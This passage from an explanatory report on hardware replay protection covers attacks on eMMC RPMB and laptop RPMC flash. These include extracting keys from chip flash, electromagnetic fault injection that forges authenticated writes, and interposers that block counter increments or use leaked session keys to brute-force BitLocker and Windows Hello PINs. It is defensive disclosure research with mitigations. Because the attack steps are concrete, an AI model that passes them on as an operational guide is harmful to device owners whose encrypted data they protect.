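The researchers repeated the accident on a test phone. They copied its 29 gigabytes of main storage and the contents of its RPMB. By then the chip had accepted 155 authenticated writes, and the anti-rollback counter in the RPMB was 0x10, or 16. They then entered wrong passwords automatically. After the thirtieth, the phone restarted and erased its data, and the anti-rollback counter had risen to 0x11.

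Next they restored the main storage but not the RPMB. The phone started normally. When they entered the correct password, it reported that the password was right but that it could not decrypt the data. Only the counter now differed from the original state, so the failure confirmed their reading of the TEE's code. Starting the phone in this condition raised the counter again, to 0x12.

Finally, they restored the main storage a second time and used the extracted authentication key to rewrite the RPMB, with the counter back at 0x10. The phone started, accepted the password and opened the original data. The chip had followed the protocol throughout. The write command had a valid MAC and the current write count, so the chip could not distinguish it from a command sent by the phone.

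The phone that the laboratory had wiped by accident was harder to recover because nobody had copied its RPMB beforehand. Fukami (2024) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Effective Mobile Forensics Through Exploiting the Memory Security*, that repeated attempts to restore the phone had raised its anti-rollback counter from 0x0A to 0x14, ten steps too high. The researchers lowered the counter one step at a time, restoring the data at each attempt, until the keystore's MAC matched. An attacker with the authentication key therefore needs a backup of the main storage but not of the RPMB, because the anti-rollback counter is a small number and the attacker can try the values below the current one.

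### The key in the chip's flash

An eMMC chip's controller needs the authentication key after every power cut, so it must store the key somewhere permanent. The eMMC standard calls for a "one time programmable" register that nobody can overwrite, erase or read. The Blackphone's storage chip, made by SK Hynix, instead kept several unencrypted copies of the key in its ordinary flash memory. The controller never outputs the key in response to a command, but the flash inside the package has its own electrical contacts, and the researchers used them to bypass the controller and read the key.

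The controller scrambles the data it writes to flash, but this did not protect the key, because the researchers could work out the scrambling pattern from a chip with known contents. They found the key in the same place on the phone's chip and on another chip of the same model. They also extracted keys from a Samsung chip and a SanDisk chip from other smartphones. These chips stored the key in different places, but also without protection. Extracting a key involves removing the chip from the circuit board and very fine soldering, which Fukami and colleagues consider within the ability of a skilled engineer.

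An attacker who has the key can change any value in the block. For example, he could lower a stored minimum firmware version, whereas the attacker Western Digital described could at most prevent that number from rising.

Fukami argues that chips that store the key this way do not fully comply with the standard. A manufacturer might reply that no command defined in the standard can read the key. This is a practical problem for buyers because a chip would behave the same at the interface under either reading. All three chips would presumably pass a test that programs a key, tries to program another and tries to read the first one back.

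The thesis contains another example of a chip's responses not matching its contents. Fukami filled five eMMC chips with data, sent each a command to erase it securely and then read the internal flash. All five returned only zeros through the ordinary interface, but two still had more than 99 per cent of the data in flash. The SanDisk model whose RPMB key had been extracted did well in this test, with less than one per cent left, so a chip may implement one security function well and another badly.

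Three chip models are too few to show how common unprotected keys are, and all three were eMMC. Fukami leaves UFS and NVMe devices to future research. The researchers expect their method to work on more phones because Qualcomm supplied the Blackphone's rollback protection as a general feature of its processors, but they did not test it on newer models. They reported their findings to Silent Circle, the company behind the phone, in June 2023 and to SK Hynix in July.

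### A write counter with nothing to compare it to

The researchers expected the phone to detect that the RPMB had been rewritten, even though they had the right key. Each of their writes had raised the chip's write counter, and the standard provides no way to lower it. A processor that stored the last count it had read would have detected the extra writes.

The Blackphone's TEE reads the write counter from the chip at every start and keeps the value only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If a write fails, it reads the counter again and uses whatever value it gets. Fukami and colleagues found no sign that the TEE compares this value with an earlier one. They suggest that the designers may have wanted to avoid locking an owner out after accidental data corruption, but did not investigate whether this was a realistic danger.

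The write counter still protected the chip from replayed commands, but the processor did not use it to check whether anyone else had written to the block.

### Substituting another chip

The TEE recomputes the authentication key when needed by encrypting fixed values with the processor's hardware-bound key. OP-TEE includes the storage chip's identifier in its calculation, but the Blackphone's TEE uses nothing about the chip, so the phone accepts any chip that holds the right key.

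Fukami reports that the researchers copied the contents of the phone's storage to another chip of the same model and put that chip in the phone, which did not detect the exchange. They had also raised the new chip's write counter to match the original's, in case the phone checked it. The phone did not check, but comparing the counter with a stored copy of the original's count would not have revealed this substitute. Someone who has the key can easily raise the counter, since at 20 milliseconds per write a new chip reaches 155 in about three seconds.

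### The fuse that kept the key from a blank chip

In a simpler attack, the attacker installs a blank chip and records the key that the processor sends to it. Automatic key programming allows the same attack on OP-TEE devices.

The Blackphone prevents this with a fuse in the processor. When the TEE starts, it checks whether the chip has a key. If not, it checks the fuse, which records whether the TEE has ever programmed a key. It sends the key only if the fuse is intact, and so only once in the phone's life. After that, it won't send the key to a blank chip or to an attacker on the wires who falsely reports that the original chip has no key.

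Manufacturers can program the key only once, so they have to time it carefully. Qualcomm's *Enable secure boot* tells manufacturers to switch on secure boot, which restricts the processor to signed software, before programming the RPMB key. The reason may be the same as on NXP's i.MX8M, where the hardware key changes when the manufacturer closes the device.

The fuse also makes repairs difficult. If the storage chip fails, the processor will not program a new one, and Fukami and colleagues conclude that the chip is supposed to be irreplaceable. İsa Coşkun, who works on car electronics, described a similar problem to the OP-TEE mailing list in May 2026. He had two identical units, one of which would not start. He copied the working unit's storage to another device, which then failed to start. When he swapped the two units' chips, neither unit worked. A developer replied that this was the intended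 result of binding the chip to the processor. The developer added that only an official procedure in a secure environment could pair them again, and that the finished product's firmware might be unable to program a key, or a fuse might block it.

The researchers got the Blackphone's key from the storage chip, which held the only copy outside the processor. The fuse worked as its designers intended, and the researchers never obtained the key from the processor.

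### Products that delete the key and clear the counter

Under the standard, both the key and the write counter are permanent, but Fukami and colleagues write that some products on the market let someone delete the key and reset the counter. They name no product and cite no source, and the thesis repeats the statement without adding details. The claim deserves some weight because it comes from specialists who take such chips apart, but a buyer cannot use it to tell which chips are affected.

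The consequences would depend on what a product can clear. If it resets the write counter but leaves the key in place, an attacker could replay write commands he had recorded earlier, each at its old count, without learning the key. If it also deletes the key, the chip becomes blank again. The Blackphone's fuse would then keep the processor from programming the chip, so an attacker would still need the key from another source. With that key, he could set up the original chip with any contents and any count, and it would still have its genuine identifier.

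Repairers and resellers have an ordinary commercial reason to want such a function. They reuse eMMC chips, and a used chip whose RPMB holds someone else's key is of little use in a device that needs the block. Rockchip (2024), whose processors run OP-TEE, says in its developer guide that if someone replaces a device's eMMC chip with a used one, old data in the RPMB can prevent the device from starting. The usual programming tool cannot remove that data, so the developer has to ask Rockchip's support staff for special firmware that clears it.

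The guide mentions clearing the data but not the key or the write counter. Firmware that knows the authentication key could overwrite the old data with normal authenticated writes, which the standard allows. The guide therefore does not confirm the researchers' claim, though it shows demand for ways to reuse a paired chip. Rockchip also lets developers avoid the problem by having the bootloader store its secure data in an ordinary flash partition, which is the default on some of its platforms. The company describes the RPMB as more secure but less convenient.

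### Weighing the remedies

The researchers propose storing the key in fuses inside the storage chip's controller, and deriving it from the chip's identifier. They also discuss having the processor remember the write counter. These measures work against different attacks:

| Measure | Original chip, rewritten with the extracted key | Substitute chip, programmed with the extracted key |
|---|---|---|
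| Key in the controller's fuses | Attacker cannot read the key from the flash | Attacker cannot read the key from the flash |
| Key derived from the chip's identifier | No protection | Phone rejects the chip, unless the attacker fakes the identifier |
| Write counter remembered by the processor | Phone detects the extra writes | No protection if the attacker sets the counter to match |

A key derived from the chip's identifier would not have stopped the restore on the test phone, because the researchers rewrote the original chip with that chip's own key. It would have stopped them from simply substituting another chip, because the phone would have used the new chip's identifier to compute a different key, which the researchers did not have.

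The phone uses an RPMB because its processor has no rewritable memory of its own, so it would have to keep the remembered write counter elsewhere. The keystore would be good enough. If the phone saved the count there under the same MAC as the disk key, an attacker who restored the old keystore would also restore the old count of 155. That count would not match the original chip's counter, which would already be higher and which he could not lower. However, a power failure after a write to the RPMB but before the phone saved the new count could cause the same mismatch and might lock out the owner, so the designer would need a safe way to recover.

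The thesis and the article differ on how much these two measures would achieve. Fukami writes in the thesis that the attack would have failed if the processor had verified both the chip's identifier and the write counter. In the article, Fukami and colleagues write that without fused key storage, all other measures make the attack more complex but bring "only a trivial increase in security". The thesis seems right about the attack that the researchers carried out, while the article's warning applies to a more determined attacker. The identifier is just a number that the chip reports, and no MAC in the RPMB protocol covers it. Someone with the extracted key could defeat both checks by setting a substitute chip's counter to the expected value and adding an interposer that reports the original chip's identifier. That is considerably more work than rewriting a chip, so "trivial" may understate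 the benefit of the checks.

Changing how the processor generates the key doesn't solve the problem either. Digi, which sells processor modules, lets manufacturers have the device generate a random RPMB key that nobody sees, so nobody can compute it from a leaked device secret. But the storage chip still needs its own copy, and if it keeps that copy in unprotected flash, an attacker can read a random key as easily as a derived one. Digi also warns that a closed device will no longer start if someone erases its eMMC after programming the key.

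Protecting the chip's copy of the key is therefore the most important measure, and only the chip's manufacturer can do so. A phone maker can ask where the controller stores the key, but can't find out by sending RPMB commands. Even storing the key in fuses would not stop an attacker who makes the controller skip the MAC check, as Fukami and Buurke did without knowing the key.

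## Fault injection against Samsung eMMC chips

The controller inside an eMMC chip is a small computer, and a few instructions in its program check whether a MAC is correct. In fault injection, an attacker physically disturbs the chip while it runs those instructions. The processor may then skip an instruction or use a corrupted value, and keep running. The attack doesn't require the key or a bug in the program.

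Fukami and Buurke used this method to write data of their choice to the RPMBs of two Samsung chips. They sent their own frames to chips with no phone attached, whereas Western Digital's attack needs a running host whose messages the attacker can hold back. They also did not have to solder wires to the flash inside the package, which is how *Exploiting RPMB authentication* read out the Blackphone's key.

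### Preliminary tests on three chips

An attacker can cause faults by briefly lowering a chip's supply voltage, altering its clock signal, shining a laser on its circuits or sending an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above it. Fukami and Buurke chose the electromagnetic pulse because it affects a small area and, unlike a laser, doesn't require thinning the chip's package. They thought voltage faults might work too, and Werling and colleagues later used voltage faults against the flash that holds a laptop's boot firmware.

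The three chips followed versions 4.41, 5.0 and 5.1 of the eMMC standard. The researchers picked Samsung models because they could obtain the controllers' firmware. To test how easily a pulse could disturb each controller, they loaded a short counting program into it that wrote its total to an unused part of a register the host can read. Without a disturbance, the total was always the same, so a wrong total from a chip that still responded meant that the pulse had changed a calculation without crashing the controller.

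All three controllers made such errors. At the best position, the error rate was around 30 per cent for the oldest chip and below 10 per cent for the 5.0 chip. X-ray images showed that the controller of the 5.1 chip sits underneath the flash memory, further from the coil. That chip stopped responding during these preliminary tests and the laboratory had no other sample, so it never tried the actual attack on the newest of the three models.

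### Writing with a wrong MAC

The researchers gave each remaining chip a key and filled the first 256 bytes of its RPMB with random values. They then sent write commands with a deliberately wrong MAC and fired a pulse while the controller was checking it. After each attempt they requested the result, as a normal host would.

Without a successful fault, the chip returned 0x0002, the code for a wrong MAC. Some pulses crashed it, and others produced a general failure or an error about the counter or the address. But on both chips, some pulses made the chip report success. The write counter had risen by one, and when the researchers read the block back, it contained their data. According to Fukami, they counted an attempt as successful only if the chip's reply also had a correct MAC.

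A host that later reads the forged data will therefore accept it, because the chip now stores that data and returns it with the right nonce and a valid MAC. The only trace within the protocol is the extra increment of the write counter, and a processor that kept no record of the counter, like the Blackphone's, would not detect it.

Once they knew the right conditions, Fukami and Buurke repeated the attack on new chips and needed fewer than ten tries on each model. Fukami gives success rates of about 30 per cent for the older model and 10 per cent for the newer one. At 10 per cent, an attacker has roughly a 60 per cent chance of succeeding within nine tries and needs 29 tries for a 95 per cent chance, so the quick result on the newer model was partly luck. The difference in rates hardly matters in practice, because a refused write doesn't change the counter and the attacker can resend the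 same frame until a pulse works.

### Damage to other data

An attacker usually wants the chip's other data to survive, since a phone with a forged version number is of little use without it. The researchers therefore filled the main storage of the new chips with data and hashed it before and after the attack. The hashes matched, and in the RPMB only the addressed block had changed.

Fukami and Buurke then repeated the attack 100 more times on each model. This corrupted the main storage of both chips in several places, but they could repair the damage by rewriting the affected sectors. The RPMB seemed unaffected. The preliminary tests had done more damage, because some pulses hit the flash memory directly and left sectors unresponsive. They advise working out the attack conditions on a spare chip of the same model and backing up the target chip before attacking it.

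The equipment cost less than 7,000 dollars, and most of it was ordinary commercial hardware. This is far more than the 100 dollars Skorobogatov spent on parts for the iPhone, but a criminal group, a repair business or a small laboratory could afford it. The attacker also needs time alone with the device and a good understanding of the eMMC protocol. The researchers had to write their own software to send commands because Linux could not control the timing precisely enough.

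Each forged write requires another successful fault, whereas an attacker who has extracted the key can write as often as they like, but one write is enough for many purposes. Fukami and Buurke are most concerned about cars, whose makers seem to rely on the RPMB more than phone makers do. NXP says that most large car manufacturers use its i.MX processors, and it recommends using the RPMB to store the values that determine which system a device starts. The researchers have not tried the attack on a complete car system or phone.

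### Why one fault was enough

Fukami and Buurke copied the firmware from the oldest chip and reconstructed the routine that checks the MAC. The 5.0 chip contained the same routine. It compares the MAC in the frame with the one the controller computed, four bytes at a time. It stops at the first difference and returns 0. If there is none, it returns 1. The calling program rejects the write if the returned value is 0 and accepts it for any other value.

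The result of the MAC check is a 32-bit number, and all but one of its 4,294,967,296 possible values mean that the MAC is correct. A fault that puts almost any value in the register holding the result therefore lets the write through.

A skipped instruction has the same effect. The calling program puts the address of the received MAC in a register that the routine also uses to return its result. If a fault makes the processor skip the call, the register still contains the address, and the program treats it as success because it is not zero.

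The third possibility is a fault in the length of the MAC, which the calling program also passes to the routine. If the fault changes this length to zero, the routine has nothing to compare, finds no difference and returns 1. The researchers couldn't tell which of the three faults had occurred in their successful attempts. They saw no defence against faults in either chip.

### Making the check harder to skip

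The simplest improvement is to accept only one unusual number as success. Fukami and Buurke suggest 0xA5C3B4D2, which differs from zero in 16 of its 32 bits. A leftover address or a randomly corrupted value would then almost certainly lead to a refusal. The documentation of Trusted Firmware-M, Arm's reference security software for microcontrollers, recommends such constants for the same reason. It also recommends setting the result to "failure" at the start and changing it only in one protected place, which helps if a fault makes the processor leave the routine early.

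A special constant doesn't help if the fault hits the instruction that acts on the result. The program should therefore check the MAC at least twice. NCC Group, a security consultancy, describes a stricter goal, double glitch resistance, which requires an attacker to disrupt three or more instructions to get past a check.

Repeating a check gives limited protection if the attacker knows when each check will happen. If he can cause one fault in 30 per cent of attempts, and the faults are independent, he can cause two in a row in 9 per cent. A random delay between the checks makes this much harder because he can no longer time the second pulse in advance.

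Measurements by Arm give an idea of how much such changes achieve. Arm's *TF-M fault injection mitigation* (2020) reports tests of MCUboot, a bootloader for microcontrollers, which should refuse to start a corrupted program:

| Protection | Tests | Corrupted program started | Size of bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 31 (5.5%) | 25.1 kB |
| Checks on the order of execution, hardened failure loop | 855 | 12 (1.4%) | 25.5 kB |
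| The above, plus unusual constants and repeated checks | 1,275 | 3 (0.2%) | 27.7 kB |

The strongest version in the table takes up about a tenth more space than the unprotected one and fails about one twenty-fourth as often. The table has no result for the still higher level that includes random delays. These figures come from a different program, so they do not predict how a hardened eMMC chip would perform. But even a rate of 0.2 per cent means one success in about 425 tries, which a patient attacker could manage. Damage to the chip might stop the attacker first, since 100 repetitions were enough to corrupt data on both Samsung models.

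The routine has another flaw, which an attacker could exploit without injecting a fault. Because it stops at the first difference, it takes slightly longer when more of the MAC is right. An attacker who could measure this precisely could guess the MAC four bytes at a time. This would take at most about 34 billion guesses, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for the whole MAC at once. At a thousand guesses per second, a single forged write would take up to 13 months, and Fukami and Buurke did not attempt it. The remedy is a constant-time comparison, which checks all 32 bytes every time, as OP-TEE does on the host side. This removes the timing difference but does not by itself protect against fault injection.

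Fukami and Buurke also mention two hardware defences from other research, a circuit that detects abnormal voltages and one that varies the resistance in the power supply at each start. Both target voltage faults, so they might do little against an electromagnetic pulse.

### Hidden commands that change the firmware

The researchers could run their counting program because Samsung's controllers accept undocumented commands that read and write the controller's memory. The eMMC standard reserves a few command numbers for manufacturers, who can use them for production and repair. Outsiders learned about Samsung's commands from code the company published.

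*eMMC hacking or how I fixed long-dead Galaxy S3 phones*, a 2017 conference talk by Avraham, explains how he copied the chips' firmware. In 2012, a firmware bug in the eMMC chips of Galaxy S3 phones began to destroy the phones without warning. Samsung released a patch for the phone's Linux kernel, and Linux's licence required it to publish the patch's source code. Avraham noticed that the patch sent the chip a reserved command followed by several erase commands with nonsensical address ranges. He worked out that the reserved command switched the chip into a hidden mode, in which the erase commands wrote to the controller's memory. A similar patch for another device contained test code for reading that memory, and he adapted this code to copy the whole firmware.

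He then found that the chip would start practically any firmware he gave it, because it didn't check for a signature. This let him repair dead phones using software alone. He suspected newer chips had the same commands, though he thought eMMC 5.1 might require signed updates.

Fukami and Buurke found the commands on all three of their chips, including the 5.1 model, and on an eMMC chip still in mass production. A commercial repair tool supports these commands. Memory protection was also switched off on the controllers, so the researchers could overwrite program code as easily as data. They conclude that this alone defeats the RPMB on the 4.41 and 5.0 chips, since an attacker can change the firmware to accept a wrong MAC. Fukami's thesis extends the conclusion to all three models, but the updated paper is more cautious because the researchers had not fully analysed the 5.1 firmware. They did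 run their own code on that chip, so it would be unwise to assume that its RPMB is safe.

This weakness may be more serious than the fault attack because it doesn't necessarily require physical access. Avraham's copying tool ran inside the phone's Linux kernel. OP-TEE can safely let that kernel relay its frames only because the storage chip rejects forged writes. A kernel that can rewrite the chip's firmware can remove that protection. Nobody has demonstrated the complete attack on a running phone, but each step appears feasible on the affected chips.

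The commands also undermine the write counter. On the 4.41 chip, some pulses accidentally overwrote the counter in the controller's working memory, and the researchers used vendor commands to restore the correct value. The same commands could presumably also set a lower value. After a forged write, the counter would then still match the last count stored by the processor.

Hardening the MAC check would not block this route, because the attacker could replace the hardened code. The manufacturer would have to disable the commands before selling the chip, or make the controller accept them only with a valid signature. Disabling the commands would not stop the fault attack. Fukami and Buurke point out that an attacker can find the right conditions without running code on the chip, by observing how pulses change the result codes of ordinary RPMB writes.

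### The public record and the untested chips

Samsung investigated the researchers' report and assigned the flaw CVE-2024-31955. NVD's *CVE-2024-31955 Detail* names only the two models the researchers successfully attacked, and describes the electromagnetic fault but not the vendor commands. A buyer who searches the database for the 5.1 chip will find no warning, although nobody has shown that the chip resists the attack.

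INCIBE's *CVE-2024-31955* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 4.9 out of 10. The protocol flaw that Western Digital disclosed scored 6.8, even though it gives an attacker much less control over the data. The lower score may reflect the greater effort a fault attack requires, but it is a poor measure of what the attacker gains. In an October 2024 assessment reproduced by GCVE (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

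Both successful attacks were on older eMMC models from one manufacturer. Other manufacturers use different controllers and firmware, which may check the MAC more or less carefully. Fukami and Buurke left UFS and NVMe to future work, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a fault-injection test of an RPMB in either. In 2017, Avraham suggested looking for similar hidden commands in Samsung's UFS chips.

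## Replay-protected counters in laptop boot flash

A PC loads its first code from a small serial flash chip on the mainboard, which also holds the state of AMD's and Intel's firmware TPMs. This type of flash has no RPMB. Some laptops use boot flash with replay-protected monotonic counters (RPMC), which give the processor authenticated counters but no protected area for data.

Intel's *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification (EAS)* described the design in 2013. JEDEC made it an industry standard, JESD260, with *Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC) for Serial Flash Devices* (2021). Intel assumed an attacker who can desolder the flash chip and rewrite or replace it, record its traffic, or insert a circuit that changes messages in transit. Werling and colleagues attacked RPMC in this way in the first public study of its security in PCs.

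### A root key, a session key and an authenticated read

Each counter has its own 256-bit root key, which the PC maker sends to the chip unencrypted in the factory. Once set, the key cannot be replaced unless it is all ones, a value used for testing.

The root key does not authenticate everyday commands. After every power-up, the processor sends the chip four bytes, *d*, and both sides compute a session key:

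*K*(session) = HMAC-SHA-256(*K*(root), *d*)

The processor adds a MAC made with the new session key, so only a sender who knows the root key can start a session. The chip can hold the session key in volatile memory. If *d* is different each time, a leaked session key is useless after the next restart.

To raise a counter, the processor sends the current count with a MAC. The chip checks both and adds one. It replies with a status code that has no MAC, so anyone could forge it. To learn the count reliably, the processor has to send a separate read request with a 12-byte random tag as a nonce. The chip returns the tag, the count and a MAC over both.

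The TPM's encrypted and authenticated state stays in the ordinary part of the flash. If it includes the current count, the firmware can recognise an old copy at the next start.

### RPMC and RPMB compared

| | RPMB in eMMC | RPMC |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data | Up to 16 megabytes | None |
| Counters | One | At least four, each with its own root key |
| Key used for messages | The programmed key | A session key, set again after every power-up |
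| What raises the counter | Every accepted write | A separate increment command |
| Reply to a write or increment | MAC and new count, but no nonce | Status code without a MAC |
| Who can request a read | Anyone | Only someone with the session key |
| Nonce in a read | 16 bytes | 12 bytes |
| At 4,294,967,295 | The counter stops and the chip refuses further writes | The standard gives no rule; the tested chips return to zero |

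An RPMB stores new data and raises its counter in one operation. With RPMC, the firmware has to do these separately and must be able to recover if the power fails in between. But an RPMC increment command contains no data, so an attacker who holds one back can only stop the count from rising, while one who holds back an RPMB write can make the chip store the wrong content.

RPMC and eMMC counters differ at their maximum value because JEDEC's RPMC standard, unlike its eMMC standard, does not specify what happens after that value. Werling and colleagues tested five chips from Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice by incrementing their counters past the maximum. The counters returned to zero after about four weeks on the Winbond chips and about six weeks on the others.

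Macronix confirmed this but considered it impractical to exploit. It calculated that a counter would take about 680 years to wrap at the minimum update interval, which matches one increment every five seconds, the shortest interval a chip can advertise under Intel's specification. The researchers wrapped a counter in only six weeks, so the chip evidently does not enforce the interval. A stronger reason to consider the attack impractical is that every increment needs a valid MAC, so an attacker must first get the session key.

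If the counter wrapped, an attacker could reuse an old TPM state once before having to go through the counter's whole range again. Wrapping would be worse for a device that used the counter as its minimum firmware version, because the device would accept every old version again.

### Old flash images on nine PCs

The researchers first tried the simplest attack on nine PCs made between 2015 and 2025. They copied the flash, changed the TPM's state (for example, by entering a wrong PIN), and shut the machine down. Then they wrote the old copy back and checked whether the TPM accepted it.

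| | With RPMC flash | Without RPMC flash |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Two detected the old image | Three detected it |
| AMD | Two detected the old image | Two accepted it |

The seven PCs that detected the old image started with an empty TPM. Windows then required the user to enter the disk's recovery key and set up a new PIN. An attacker can therefore still lock the owner out temporarily, but gets no extra guesses at the PIN.

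Intel's machines passed even without RPMC. According to earlier research by Dmitry Sklyarov, which the study cites, Intel's security processor has a timer-based counter for PCs whose flash lacks RPMC. AMD's processors seem to have no such fallback. Of the two desktops that accepted the old image, one had a Zen 2 processor from 2019 and the other a recent Zen 5. Two machines can't represent all of AMD's products, but these processors are several generations apart and behaved the same way.

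### Blocked increments on AMD laptops

On AMD laptops with RPMC, an attacker has to interfere with the counter as well. The researchers removed the flash chip from an HP OmniBook 3 and reconnected it through an interposer, a small circuit board that can read, block or answer messages between processor and flash. It needed no key. Suppose the counter stands at 70:

1. The attacker copies the TPM state, which contains the count 70.
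2. He enters a wrong PIN. The TPM saves a new state with the count 71, and the processor tells the flash chip to raise its counter.
3. The interposer blocks that command and returns the status code for success. The chip's counter is still at 70.
4. The attacker restarts the laptop and writes the old state back. The processor reads the counter, receives a genuine reply with the value 70, and finds the same number in the old state.

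AMD's firmware did not perform an authenticated read after an increment. It relied on the status code, the only response that the attacker could forge. The read at the next start did not reveal the forgery, because the chip correctly reported a counter that had not been incremented. Because the fault is in the processor's firmware, the attack should work with any maker's RPMC flash. The researchers also expect it to work when the laptop uses Microsoft's Pluton TPM, because they saw the same unconfirmed increments there.

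To prevent this, the processor has to read the counter after each increment, with a new random tag, and check that the value is exactly one higher. It should do this before the TPM reports a wrong PIN, or the attacker could cut the power between the report and the check and make a guess that isn't counted.

If an attacker blocked a write and forged a success reply, an RPMB host that checks the chip's reply to each write, as OP-TEE does, would detect this without a separate read.

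### The session key that Winbond's chips leaked

Intel's processors confirm each increment with an authenticated read, so an attack that blocks the increment command fails. That confirmation is reliable only while the session key is secret. The researchers found a way to extract the key from flash made by Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market for this type of memory.

The researchers briefly disturbed the chip's power supply while it was processing the command that sets a session key. When they then asked for the chip's status, the reply sometimes contained the key. The command did not need a valid MAC. They think the chip uses the same register for MAC results and replies, and that the fault stops it from clearing the register in time. The attack worked on chips from two Winbond product lines and on a laptop's flash. It is easier than extracting the Blackphone's RPMB key because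 the attacker does not have to reach the memory inside the package.

An interposer with the session key can answer every read with a count of the attacker's choice, the right tag and a correct MAC. Intel's firmware sent the same four bytes, with the value 1, for every counter at every start, so each counter always got the same session key. A new session key at each restart should have forced the attacker to repeat the fault, because the root key remains secret. On a Framework Laptop 13, the researchers extracted the keys once and used them from then on.

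The constant is harmless as long as the flash's key does not leak. Without the key, an attacker would have to record about 2⁴⁸ genuine replies and then make about as many attempts before one of the recorded tags came up again. Random values for *d* would raise both numbers to 2⁶⁴, but even 2⁴⁸ is far too many to be practical.

GigaDevice's chip had a milder fault. Disturbing a read made it return a wrong count with a correct MAC in about one attempt in ten. The attacker could not choose the value, which makes the fault hard to use against a TPM. Macronix's chips resisted the study's voltage faults, but the study did not test electromagnetic pulses, which Fukami and Buurke had used on eMMC chips.

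One of the chips that leaked its key belongs to Winbond's W25R-JV series. Winbond lists AI servers among the target uses of that series, so the fault also matters outside laptops.

### Guessing the PIN

Windows Hello, the sign-in system in Windows 11, accepts PINs as short as four digits. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can ask for a PIN before the operating system starts. The TPM limits guesses at both PINs. According to Microsoft's documentation, it locks after 32 failures and then allows one more attempt every ten minutes. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs at that rate would take about 69 days.

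The researchers connected a device that read the screen and operated the keyboard, and they restored the TPM's state at each restart. On the HP laptop, they used the blocked increments to attack Windows Hello. Windows required a restart after five wrong PINs, which limited them to about four guesses per minute. On the Framework laptop, they used the leaked key to attack BitLocker, whose prompt has no such limit of its own. Each restart therefore gave them the full 32 guesses, and they reached about 34 per minute. Either method could be used against either kind of PIN.

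| PIN length | TPM limit working as documented | Attack on Windows Hello | Attack on BitLocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours, if an administrator allows so short a PIN |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

These are worst cases, calculated from the measured speeds. In the demonstrations, the researchers set the PINs themselves and started the search close to them, so each took 236 guesses. The Windows Hello PIN took 57 minutes, not counting an interruption to fix the script, and the BitLocker PIN took just under seven minutes.

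The 69-day baseline may be too low. On several of the laptops, the TPM allowed only one further attempt every two hours, which would raise the baseline to 833 days. The attack is just as fast on these laptops because it resets the count before the delay begins.

The parts for the interposer cost only a few euros, according to TU Berlin's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026), but an attacker has to open the laptop and desolder a chip. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports that the researchers also had to slow the connection to the flash in the laptops' firmware settings because their board could not keep up. That is a lot of work for an ordinary thief, but it may well be worthwhile for someone who wants a particular employee's laptop, because the PIN can also unlock keys stored on the device and give access to the employer's services.

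### Microsoft's requirements for firmware TPMs

Microsoft had foreseen rollbacks and added an RPMC requirement to its hardware rules for Windows 10. The 2015 rules did not mention RPMC, but those for version 1703 required it for firmware TPMs, starting with consumer machines in 2019 and commercial ones in 2020. In March 2019, before the requirement reached commercial machines, Microsoft replaced it with a more general one. From October 2020, a TPM that kept its state in external memory had to protect that state against rollback if the platform had suitable hardware. The rule listed RPMB and RPMC as examples of suitable storage.

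The Windows 11 rules also do not specify a method. They require rollback protection on Intel platforms with sufficiently recent TPM firmware, AMD platforms with "Zen 2 (4000 series) or newer", and Qualcomm platforms whose storage supports RPMB. The older of the two AMD desktops had a Ryzen 5 3600, which is Zen 2 but not from the 4000 series, so it may not be covered. The newer one, with a Ryzen 5 9600X, appears to be covered. Werling and colleagues say that AMD's desktops arguably do not meet the requirement.

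The HP laptop shows a different weakness in the rules: requiring replay-protected storage doesn't ensure that the processor checks whether the counter moved. The laptop had RPMC flash and carried Microsoft's Copilot+ branding, and its firmware used the counter at every wrong PIN. Microsoft could close this gap by testing machines with an interposer that blocks increments.

### What firmware can repair

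AMD can correct its fault with an update that adds the missing read. The update must also stop the processor from running the older, vulnerable firmware, for instance by burning a fuse. The researchers reported the problem in February 2026, and AMD confirmed it on 17 November. AMD plans updates for most of the affected processors between then and February 2027. It lists the flaw as CVE-2026-43613 and scores it 5.1 out of 10, according to the Chinese news report *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年：如今只需20天* (快科技, 2026).

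AMD desktops without RPMC are harder to protect because their flash has no counter for an update to check. The researchers told AMD about them only in November 2026. Linux users can check whether many AMD processors use replay protection with the firmware update tool fwupd. No comparable tool exists for Intel.

No update to the PC can stop Winbond's chips from leaking. Winbond first heard about faults in its chips in January 2025 and about the leaked key in April 2026. By November it was still evaluating the problem and considering a new version of the chip, but had not promised one.

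Intel at first rejected the report about its constant, then reopened the case and classed the problem as a weakness that is not exploitable by itself. The researchers accept that description. According to TU Berlin, Intel attributes the problem to another company's flash. Random values for *d* would help, but an attacker could then extract a new key after each restart, which the researchers consider feasible. They recommend that Intel return to its timer-based counter on machines with Winbond flash. This seems sensible as a stopgap, though they tested that counter only by restoring old images.

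Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderately severe, which did not warrant an immediate fix, and decided to recommend PINs of at least six digits. The researchers advise adding two digits to any existing PIN. They also propose that Windows lock a PIN permanently after 32 failures, since the user can reset it online. A longer PIN helps more here, because an attacker who can restore the failure count can keep it below the limit.

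GigaDevice asked for details so it could reproduce the wrong counts, and JEDEC said it would forward the suggestions about wrapping counters to the responsible committee.

RPMC also makes repairs harder. When a faulty power supply destroyed the flash chip in the researchers' Framework laptop, the processor would not accept a replacement with a different root key, and nobody could give them the original key. Framework advertises its laptops as easy to repair, but it could only offer to replace the whole mainboard.

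## ArmoredWitness, a log witness on a board with RPMB

ArmoredWitness is a small networked computer that checks public logs and signs what it has checked. It must keep a record of what it has signed. Its board has an eMMC chip with an RPMB, which its published code uses to store firmware versions. The code keeps the record of the logs in ordinary flash, although replay-protected storage seems ideal for it.

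### What a witness signs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator should only add to. The Go programming language uses one to record the hashes of software packages, so developers can check that they all receive the same code. The operator regularly publishes a checkpoint, a short signed record of the log's length and a root hash that commits to every entry.

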